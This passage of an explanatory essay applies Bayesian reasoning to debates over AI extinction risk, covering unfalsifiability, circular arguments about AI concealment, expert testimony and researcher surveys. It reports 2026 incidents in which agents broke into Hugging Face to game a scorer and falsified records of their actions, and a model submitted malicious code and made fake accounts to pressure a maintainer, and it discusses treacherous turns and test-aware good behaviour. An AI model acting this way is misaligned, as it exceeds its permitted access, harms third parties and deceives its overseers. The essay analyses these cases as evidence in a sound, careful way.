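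Other hypotheses survive because their supporters revise them after each result. Suppose that before testing a system, someone thinks there is an 8% chance that it is hostile and will show it, and a 2% chance that it is hostile and will hide it. The tests find nothing, which rules out the first possibility and raises the second to only about 2.2%. If the person says "of course, it must be hiding" and stays at 10%, they have moved the 8% from the possibility that was ruled out to one they had thought much less likely.

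This is hard to detect from the final theory alone, because someone else could have believed all along that a hostile system would hide. A critic has to check what the person said before the test, which is easier if that person wrote down probabilities.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen called the case for catastrophe unscientific and asked what would falsify it. Proponents should try to answer, but a claim that nobody can test in time may still be true. If AI systems would turn on people only once nobody could stop them, no safe experiment could show this beforehand. The opposite claim, that such systems would stay friendly, is just as hard to test.

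Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, make the charge in more detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence, but they say the theory should make testable predictions about earlier systems and makes none. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easily developers would get these models to act friendly, yet always found the new evidence compatible with their views.

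It matters whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had always been too vague to be wrong, although Barnett and colleagues say it doesn't. If they reinterpreted a failed prediction, they should have lowered their confidence. If their theory was only ever about systems strong enough to overpower people, friendly chatbots are only slight evidence against it, and unfriendly ones only slight evidence for it. Either possibility makes the book's great confidence harder to justify, without making the theory false.

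Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of friendly AI to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison the office. That suspicion is silly because very few colleagues are poisoners, and the cookies don't change this low prior. There is no comparable record for advanced AI, so people disagree about the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly, which makes friendliness weaker evidence of good intentions than a spontaneous gift. The comparison still shows that friendliness isn't a sign of hostility.

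Yudkowsky and Soares also cite bad behaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot's antisemitic outbursts. They say these cases are just what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. By the averaging rule, they must count the absence of such behaviour as at least slight evidence against the theory. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human, so it fits "human drives" better. But humans lie, cheat, flatter and kill, so it is hard to think of a misdeed that "human drives" would rule out. Models do behave strangely when given inputs designed to confuse them. Barnett and colleagues set this behaviour aside because future systems may not face such inputs. They may be right, but excluding it protects their theory from the evidence that fits it worst.

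One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay objects to counting only empirical evidence. Theoretical arguments can have force too, and both sides use them. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists on the same topic and found that both relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values.

The two sides disagree about something people may be able to observe. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to spend a long time in a position like Microsoft's, too powerful to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think the solutions have to work the first time an AI is strong enough to win. A long middle period would make the treacherous turn partly testable. Some hostile systems would probably misjudge their strength and turn too early, and Bostrom himself allows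 for a brief moment when an AI has thought of deceiving people but hasn't yet hidden that thought. If capable, closely watched systems operated for many years without a premature attempt, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

### Whether theory could settle it

Testing directly whether AI causes extinction would be reckless, and even indirect tests may require building more powerful systems. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) therefore ask in *Extinction Risks from AI* whether researchers could use formal models instead. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, but take no position on whether it is true.

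They explain their method with an example in which Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is otherwise. Similarly, a model that tests the argument about extreme goals must include what the argument depends on. Human extinction must be a possible outcome. Things people care about, such as happiness, can't be simple labels, and the AI must be able to take almost anything apart for resources. It must also have some way around restrictions, such as persuading people or copying itself. The boat-racing game described earlier isn't enough, because humanity can't die out in it.

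Each of these requirements makes a model harder to solve. The real world meets all of them, but it is far too complicated for anyone to work out an AI's best strategy. The simple games that experts can solve leave out too much. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that if the danger is real, current scientific methods might not be able to detect it.

They haven't proved that every adequate model is too hard, and they suggest researchers might split the problem into smaller parts and study each with a manageable model. But if they are right about the difficulty, the lack of a rigorous proof of the danger is almost no evidence of safety. Even a proof wouldn't show how far a real AI could pursue its goal, because the hypothesis only covers goals pursued to the extreme.

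### Circles that carry evidence and circles that don't

Calling an AI's behaviour "concealment" assumes that it has something to conceal, so using that behaviour as evidence of hostility can look circular. In *The problem of circularity in evidence, argument, and explanation*, Hahn (2011) reviews seemingly circular arguments in psychology and asks whether circularity is their flaw. Such an argument can still have force, as with the electron tracks described earlier. Hahn and Oaksford analyse it by separating the observation, its interpretation and the claim.

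Suppose investigators find a gap in an AI system's activity log. Assume that a hostile system conceals something 30% of the time, that a non-hostile system never does, and that concealment leaves a gap in 90% of cases. Without concealment, ordinary faults leave a gap 5% of the time. A gap is then about six times as likely if the system is hostile, and it raises a 10% probability of hostility to about 40%. If ordinary faults left gaps 25% of the time, the probability would rise only to about 17%. Interpreting the gap as concealment is equally circular in both cases, so the evidence is weaker in the second because ordinary faults explain the gap better.

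An empty circular argument has no such observation to support it. One example is "The system is hostile, because its good behaviour is an act, and we know it is an act because the system is hostile." This gives no reason to believe the system is hostile, since a harmless system would behave well too. The same flaw appears in "The system is safe, because its attack was only role-play, and we know it was role-play because a safe system wouldn't mean it."

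### What the 2026 incidents are evidence of

In July 2026, some AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their actions.

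This is strong evidence that training can produce capable systems that pursue a goal past limits they recognise. It is poor evidence for the treacherous turn, because a system waiting until nobody could stop it would not have attacked so early. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

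To see how one incident can support one worry and weaken another, suppose someone had considered three possibilities for these agents:

| Possibility | Before | Chance of such an attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and carefully hiding it | 5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Will chase a score past any limit | 25% | 30% | 91% |
| Neither | 70% | 1% | 8% |

These inputs are invented. The result isn't reassuring, because a much more powerful system that ignored limits could cause a catastrophe without any secret plan. But someone who cites the break-in as proof of hidden hostility has become more confident in the wrong hypothesis.

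The incident is also weaker evidence about the models most people use, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. The finding about deception has limits too. The investigators concentrated on one week, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

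The other incident took place during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though nobody was harmed.

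Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. If it had good grounds for believing this, the attacks would reveal little about its willingness to harm real people. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These answers are evidence independent of the model's excuse, so a belief that it was in a simulation doesn't explain the attacks away. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

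Counting every incident as another confirmation of the same danger would be a mistake. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that people have lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their restrictions, earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI allowed access on purpose. He thinks the cases shared a lack of monitoring, which is a failure by people. Uneventful runs also count as evidence. After four earlier incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as severe. How reassuring this is depends on how reliably Claude would have spotted one.

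AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Someone might suspect that these models are only behaving well because they know about the test. The averaging rule allows this suspicion, as these invented numbers show for a 10% prior of hidden hostility:

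| What the model does | If hostile | If harmless | Probability of hostility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 15% | 2% | 45% |
| Holds back and mentions a test | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Holds back without mentioning one | 25% | 68% | 4% |

In this example, the probability that the model is hostile rises if it holds back and mentions a test, but falls if it holds back without mentioning one. If we know only that the model held back, the probability falls to about 9%. The example assumes that hostile models mention tests twice as often as harmless ones. This is doubtful, because a harmless model that is good at recognising tests might mention them just as often, and then mentioning a test would not be evidence of hostility.

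Better tests could help settle this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. A hostile model that can't tell the two apart must either behave well in real use too or risk exposing itself during a test.

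## Appeal to the authority of a single expert

Few people will test an AI system or read its transcripts, so most of what the public believes about the danger comes from experts. Textbooks nevertheless list the appeal to authority as a fallacy. Hahn explains that it often is one, because "authority" can mean power, and a powerful person may be no more likely to say something when it is true than when it is false. People with relevant knowledge usually are more likely to say something when it is true. An expert's warning is evidence of danger if the expert would be more likely to give it if the danger were real.

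### Expertise and trustworthiness

*The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) represents an appeal to an expert's authority with a Bayesian network, a diagram of what affects what, with probabilities attached. In this network, what an expert says depends on whether the claim is true, on the expert's expertise (the ability to give accurate information) and on the expert's trustworthiness (the intention to give it). *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of a carpenter who knows about wood but not about neurosurgery, and who may recommend the wrong wood if she has a surplus to sell.

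These two qualities give four kinds of source. The listener estimates how likely each kind would be to make the statement if it were true, then averages these estimates, weighted by how probable each kind is. The listener then does the same for the case where the statement is false. The likelihood ratio is the first average divided by the second.

In two experiments by Harris and colleagues, participants rated how convincing a claim was after a fictitious expert supported it, and their ratings broadly matched the network's predictions. In *Trump supported it?!*, Madsen (2016) tested a similar model with real politicians, asking 252 Americans how likely an unnamed policy was to be good if a particular presidential candidate supported it. On average, they thought a trustworthy expert would support a good policy 80% of the time and a bad one 23% of the time. For an untrustworthy expert, the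 figures were 35% and 60%, so that expert's support would be evidence against the policy.

The participants, most of them Democrats, gave Donald Trump average scores of 18 out of 100 for trustworthiness and 20 for expertise. With these averages, the model implies that his support lowers the probability that a policy is good from 50% to 31%, which was also the participants' average answer. The model accounted for 82% of the variation in average answers, but less than half of the variation between individuals. This suggests that people combine their opinions of a source's trustworthiness and expertise in roughly the right way. It doesn't show that those opinions are accurate, and someone who distrusts every expert on the other side of the AI debate could follow the model perfectly.

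The content of an argument matters as well as its source. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) asked 97 school students to rate arguments such as "this drug is safe, because fifty experiments found no side effects". The arguments cited either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. As in the earlier studies of arguments from ignorance, the better source and the larger number of experiments both raised the ratings. The new finding was that the two together raised the ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects.

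In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates read claims about an energy drink. Athletes' praise for the drink changed their minds more when a consumer watchdog reported it than when it appeared in a spam email. When the evidence was laboratory statistics, the source made no significant difference. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with their theory, but the students may have been too trusting, since a spammer can invent statistics as easily as quotations.

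A partly reliable source can raise belief only up to a limit, however striking the evidence it reports. If there is a 60% chance that a source reports the truth and a 40% chance that its reports are no better than coin flips, it can raise a listener's belief in a claim from 50% to at most 80%. An AI researcher who says "I have seen terrifying results" therefore gains little from stronger wording and would do better to publish the results.

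### Walton's questions about experts

Walton's scheme for arguments from expert opinion comes with six critical questions. Most of them correspond to a part of the model:

| Question | What the answer affects |
|---|---|
| How good an expert is this person? | The probability of expertise |
| Is the claim in their field? | The probability of expertise on this particular claim |
| What exactly did they say? | Which claim the testimony supports |
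| Are they trustworthy, or are they biased? | The probability of trustworthiness |
| Do other experts agree? | How their testimony combines with other people's |
| What evidence do they have? | How closely even an honest expert's opinion would follow the truth |

Hahn and Hornikx (2016), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, discuss a difficulty that Walton and his co-authors raised themselves. Even if the proponent answers all six questions well, there may be a relevant seventh, so it is unclear whether the listener must accept the claim. In a Bayesian model, the listener never has to move from good answers to outright acceptance, because each answer only changes the probability that the claim is true.

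The model also accounts for rival explanations. In an example from Hahn and Hornikx, seeing a wet lawn raises the probability of rain from 10% to 49%, and then seeing that the sprinkler is on lowers it to 11%. A financial motive can explain a warning about AI in the same way, to an extent that depends on how likely the motive was to produce that warning. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* adds that the questions should draw on research into how well experts perform, which much of the theoretical work has neglected.

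### What one warning is worth

A simpler model is enough for most public warnings. Suppose a source is reliable with probability r, and that a reliable source warns if the danger is serious and stays quiet if it isn't. An unreliable source warns at some rate a, whatever the truth. Then:

P(warning | serious danger) = r + (1 − r)a

P(warning | no serious danger) = (1 − r)a

likelihood ratio = [r + (1 − r)a] ÷ [(1 − r)a]

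The table shows the effect on a listener who thinks the source is 50% likely to be reliable and gave the danger a 20% chance of being serious:

| Rate at which an unreliable source would warn (a) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of serious danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 35% |
| 50% | 3 | 43% |
| 10% | 11 | 73% |

These are probabilities that the danger is serious, not that a catastrophe will happen. Suppose the listener thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if the danger is serious and 1% if it isn't. A warning with a ratio of 3 then raises the overall probability of catastrophe from about 4% to 7%, and a ratio of 11 raises it to about 11%. More such warnings could not raise it above 15%.

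Madsen and colleagues explain that someone who hears an unexpected claim should believe it a little more and trust the speaker a little less. If a sceptic gives serious danger a 5% chance and sets both r and a at 50%, the warning raises the probability of serious danger to 14% but lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 50% to 9%.

It would be a mistake to count the implausibility of the claim twice, once against the speaker and once against what the speaker said. The sceptic might do this by lowering r to 9% because "only an unreliable person would say that", and then using the lower r to assess the warning. The probability of serious danger would then be about 6% instead of 14%.

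### Hype and statements against interest

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, critics such as LaBossiere suspect that the warning is hype meant to promote the product and win favourable rules. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the same charge against Anthropic and OpenAI. If the charge is right, an unreliable leader would warn even if there were no danger, so a is high. With a at 90%, for example, the likelihood ratio is about 2.

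Other people read the same warning as a statement against interest, because it might frighten customers, invite strict laws, or help someone sue the company later. A leader who cared only about profit would then keep quiet, so a might be 10% and the ratio 11. Someone who finds the two readings equally plausible should average the two values of a, which gives 50% and a ratio of 3. Averaging the two ratios instead would give more than 6, which is far too high, because an unreliable leader is much more likely to warn if the hype reading is correct.

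The hype reading alone can't make a warning worthless as evidence. Even if every unreliable leader would warn, the ratio would still be 2 when r is 50%, because a reliable leader would have kept quiet if there were no danger. A critic who thinks the warning is no evidence must set r at zero and so claim that this leader's statements are unrelated to the truth.

The same critic should then ignore the leader's reassurances too. Suppose that every leader must either warn or reassure. If a leader would warn 90% of the time and reassure 10% of the time when dishonest, a reassurance from them would divide the odds of serious danger by 11. People who accuse the laboratories of exaggerating the danger should therefore find it very reassuring when a laboratory plays it down. Those who think the laboratories usually play it down should take little comfort from a reassurance and be more alarmed by a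 warning.

A warner's eagerness to persuade is poor evidence of good or bad faith, because sincere and insincere warners would both be eager. *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* points out that a warner has more to gain than attention or donations, because if the danger is real, being believed may save the warner's own life.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

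PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He therefore gave up money and gains nothing if his warning raises Anthropic's valuation. His warning fits the "against interest" reading better than any chief executive's could. However, he still holds shares in OpenAI, and a post with over 115 million views can bring its author other benefits. His a is probably lower than a chief executive's, but 10% may be too low.

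Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what competition would do later. Someone trying to damage the company would probably have left out the first statement, so its inclusion makes the rest of his account more credible.

Much of what Coxon said was about his colleagues. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people sound more afraid in private than in the press. He was in a good position to know this. Hubinger agreed publicly, and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. These statements are good evidence that the fear is sincere, which counts against the view that the warnings are hype. But a reliable source must also be accurate, and sincere people can be wrong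 about AI.

Selection also weakens the evidence, because the public hears about the employee who resigns and not about the thousands who stay. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 employees, and the chance that any one of them resigns with a public warning is 0.3% if the danger is serious and 0.1% if it isn't. For an employee chosen in advance, such a resignation has a likelihood ratio of 3. But the chance that at least one employee resigns this way is 99.8% if the danger is serious and 86% if it isn't, a ratio of only about 1.15. Someone who learns only that "a researcher has quit over safety" has therefore learned little about the danger. Most of the evidence comes from the details of who resigned and what they gave up.

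Hubinger's estimate of over 10% suffers less from this problem, because a careful listener might have chosen to ask Anthropic's head of alignment science anyway. His *a* could still be high for an honest reason, since people already worried about AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) notes that he considers current models low-risk, so his estimate is about systems that don't exist yet.

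He also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. This statement deserves more weight than his estimate because it is unflattering to his employer and concerns work his job requires him to know about. The estimate, by contrast, also depends on how governments, rival companies and future AI systems will behave.

The size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for his claim. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with the 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 and the roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had made people receptive to Coxon. The blog post *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* also recalls a former OpenAI engineer who in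 2023 was wrongly certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. This is a reason to raise *a* for insiders generally, though one remembered false alarm is little evidence of how common they are.

### What machine learning experts are experts in

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Lichtenberg reports that he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Bengio gives similar warnings, while LeCun thinks the fears are badly mistaken.

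A listener who sets r and a at 50% for both Hinton and LeCun should multiply the odds of serious danger by 3 for Hinton's warning. If LeCun would also deny the danger half the time when unreliable, his denial brings the odds back to their starting value. Citing either man's prizes won't break the tie. Their interests might help a little, since Hinton gave up a job before warning, while LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, which had commercial reasons to oppose strict rules on AI. Bengio runs a non-profit that develops safer AI and could benefit from donors' fears. None of this is strong evidence of dishonesty, and it would be odd to mention only the interests of people one disagrees with.

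It is harder to judge whether the claim falls within the expert's field. Whether training tends to produce goals that nobody intended is a question about machine learning, but whether companies would release such systems anyway, whether governments would react in time, and whether an AI could defeat an army are questions about economics, politics and war. A listener might reasonably set r at 80% for Hinton on how capable AI will become and at 20% on whether people would lose control of it. With a at 50%, his testimony has a likelihood ratio of 9 on capability but only 1.5 on loss of control. The same discount applies when LeCun predicts that people will correct failures in time.

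Coxon's expertise is similarly divided. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and that he resigned over the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. He is well placed to judge how quickly models are improving, but has no obvious advantage over a historian in judging whether society could cope.

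Experts' forecasts can change a great deal, even within their own field. Hinton thought general AI was decades away until he shortened his estimate in 2023. The change shows that he responds to evidence, but also that his earlier forecast, based on much the same expertise, now seems wrong to him.

Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* goes further and argues that appeals to expert opinion are weak in general, because experts suffer from the same biases as novices. That is a good reason to lower r, but not to zero, because a biased expert may still be more likely to give a warning when it is true than when it is false. The argument also doesn't help the opposing side, whose experts presumably have biases too.

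### Attacking the person

An ad hominem argument answers a claim by criticising whoever made it. *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) treats it as a claim about the source's reliability. "He knows nothing about politics" lowers r. "She would say that anyway, because she owns shares" raises a. Both can be good arguments if they are true and relevant. Relevance depends on the content of the remark. For example, a single argument with his wife is a poor reason to ignore a politician's views on family values, but cheating on her is a better one.

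Oaksford and Hahn show that such attacks should matter most to people who know little else about the subject. An investor who is 50% confident in a tip before hearing it from an almost completely trusted adviser should become 99.5% confident in it. If the investor then learns that the adviser is a sociopath and lowers r to 50%, that confidence should fall to 75%. But a patient who was already 80% sure that smoking is harmful should still be 92% sure after learning that the doctor who warned them also smokes.

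An attack of this kind can at most set r to zero, which returns a person's belief to what it was before the warning. It can lower belief below that level only if the source tends to say the opposite of the truth.

The most common personal attack on these leaders is that they would stop building AI if they really believed it could kill everyone. This resembles the attack on the smoking doctor. Continuing to build AI is some evidence of insincerity, and it would be strong evidence if sincere people would nearly always stop. But a sincere leader might continue because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. That belief may be self-serving and still be sincere. The attack doesn't apply to Coxon, who did stop.

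To see how people respond to such attacks, Oaksford and Hahn asked 32 students to rate short dialogues. In one, a speaker mentions someone's argument that Ford cars drive better, and a friend replies that this person doesn't know the first thing about cars. On average, the attacks lowered belief in the disputed claims from 50% to 37%. Pragma-dialectics predicts that attacks that break its rules of discussion should be less effective than criticism that follows them, but Oaksford and Hahn found no clear difference. In earlier studies, people had judged the rule-breaking attacks less *reasonable*, so they may consider an attack rude and still learn something from it.

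The sample was small, but a later experiment in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* also found that people are very sensitive to whether an attack is relevant. The paper concludes that jurors probably can't disregard a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to. Readers of AI news probably can't ignore personal criticism either, so it is better for them to ask exactly what it changes, and by how much.

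### When an argument replaces its author

Eliezer Yudkowsky's slogan "argument screens off authority" means that an expert's opinion is useful mainly as a sign that good arguments exist. Once a reader has the arguments and can judge them, the expert's authority should add no further evidence. For example, if a reader can check every line of a mathematician's proof, the mathematician's fame and honesty no longer matter.

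This holds completely only if the reader can judge the argument as well as the expert can and the expert has no other evidence. Neither condition is usually met for AI. The careful reader in the earlier example would catch 80% of false warnings, and finding no flaw raised that reader's probability from 2% to 9%. Suppose an honest expert would catch half of the flaws that this reader misses. If the expert also finds no flaw, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 17%. If the expert would catch only flaws that the reader would also catch, the endorsement adds nothing.

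Staff at the laboratories also see models before the public does, so Axios thinks it would be reckless not to take them seriously. Their testimony can therefore be stronger evidence than the arguments they publish. But Axios concedes that the warnings are too vague for outsiders to check. Until insiders release the evidence, the strength of an appeal to their authority depends entirely on r and a.

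Screening off also protects an argument from personal attacks. Outsiders can examine Coxon's claim that competition pushes companies to cut corners, so his shares in OpenAI hardly matter when judging it. The shares matter more when judging his report of what executives say in private, because the public has to take that report largely on trust.

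## Appeal to what most experts think

People who have to take one insider's word on trust can ask whether other experts agree. A large number of believers can be strong evidence for a belief if each person is somewhat more likely to hold it if it is true than if it is false, and they didn't all get it from the same source. Textbooks also list the appeal to the majority as a fallacy, because popular beliefs are often false.

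### When many people outweigh one

Suppose a hundred people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and 55 of them say yes. Each yes has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and each no cancels one yes. The ten remaining yeses give a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A single expert who is right 90% of the time gives a ratio of only 9, so a narrow majority of mediocre judges can provide stronger evidence than one very good judge.

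Hornikx, Harris and Boekema (2018) studied this trade-off in *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed to counter an expert opinion?* They calculated the number with Bayes' rule, then asked participants to estimate it. The participants responded to the factors that should matter, and their estimates were fairly close to the calculated numbers. Under Bayes' rule, if an expert is right 80% of the time and laypeople 55%, seven independent laypeople are enough to cancel the expert. If laypeople are right only 51% of the time, it takes 35, and if they are guessing, no number is enough.

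*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents to an American poll in September 2026 saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The poll followed a series of warnings from people in the industry. If most respondents were repeating what they had heard from Coxon and Hubinger, the poll adds almost nothing to the evidence those two had already provided. It is still good evidence of what voters might support.

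### Why a hundred experts can count as five

Experts also share sources. They read the same papers, attend the same conferences and follow the same news, so when one is wrong the others are often wrong in the same direction. The correlation between their errors measures this. It is zero if one expert's error reveals nothing about another's, and one if they all make the same error. If every pair of experts has the same correlation, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

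number of experts ÷ [1 + (number of experts − 1) × correlation]

For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about five. Suppose the experts are predicting the year of some event, and each is typically wrong by ten years. Their average would typically be wrong by one year if their errors were independent, but with this correlation it would be wrong by about four and a half. Asking more people hardly helps, because even a million such experts would be equivalent to only five independent ones.

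Nobody has measured this correlation for AI researchers, but their forecasts do move together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports when researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. These dates are 13 years apart, so at least one forecast was wrong by six and a half years or more, even though each combined the answers of hundreds of people. The researchers had presumably all reacted to the same events, such as the release of ChatGPT.

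In an extreme case, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers one of Grace and colleagues' questions (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their answers should not be treated as 241 independent opinions, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included earlier surveys of the same kind. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates.

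### Where 5%, 3% and 25% come from

People who say that experts are worried often quote the median estimate of 5% that Grace and colleagues found for extinction or a similar loss of power. Those who think the worry is exaggerated can quote *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% in a February 2026 survey before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts whether they agreed with various statements rather than for probabilities.

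| Survey | Date | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues, of whom 1,321 got this wording | 15% | Probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, of whom 3,718 answered this question | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
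| Field | Published 2025 | 111 AI experts | About 10% | Agree or disagree: "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers | No rate given | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The figures of 5%, 3% and 25% are compatible. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance at some point in the future but worry most about fake news because it is already here. That researcher would match the median of 5% and be among the 97% who named something else. Grace and colleagues found much the same priorities when they asked about eleven possible problems. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

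The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They used about fifty categories, and the largest, malicious use, had only 10.6%. "Alignment and control" had another 4% and "disempowerment" 1%. Adding these to existential risk (3.4%) gives at most 8.4%, about the same as misinformation. That total overstates how many people worry about catastrophe, since someone can worry about control without expecting a catastrophe, but 3.4% is probably too low.

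The first two surveys are still in some tension. We might expect someone who really believed that everyone had a one in twenty chance of being killed by AI to name that as their main worry. Few did, so many of those who say 5% may regard the danger as remote, or may not have thought hard about what the number means.

The 25% comes from people who mostly work on such risks because they already think them serious. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views. The question also covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. Respondents disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major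 influence on it.

In Field's survey of attitudes, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and keeps hearing 50% could reasonably hold both attitudes.

### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. Asking instead about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome raised it to 10%. The median should not have been higher for this version, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is between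 groups rather than within any one person's answers. Mentioning a specific route probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as in the conjunction fallacy.

Other changes had larger effects. Asking about automating every occupation instead of every task moved the date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2116. The two questions aren't quite equivalent, but the difference between them seems too small to justify a gap of nearly seventy years.

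In the most dramatic example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament team, which ran the forecasting contest described earlier, showed some college graduates the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to estimate existential risk in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages.

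AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey by Grace and colleagues, doubts that this explains the 5%. Someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have probably come across other small risks, give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. These are good replies to the idea that 5% is a clumsy way of writing a tiny number, but they don't show what AI researchers would say if asked for odds, because all three versions of the extinction question asked for a probability instead.

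Even professional forecasters have trouble with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched a regular survey of AI experts, needed a correction after readers objected to how it treated a question that involved predicting other people's judgements.

### Who answers

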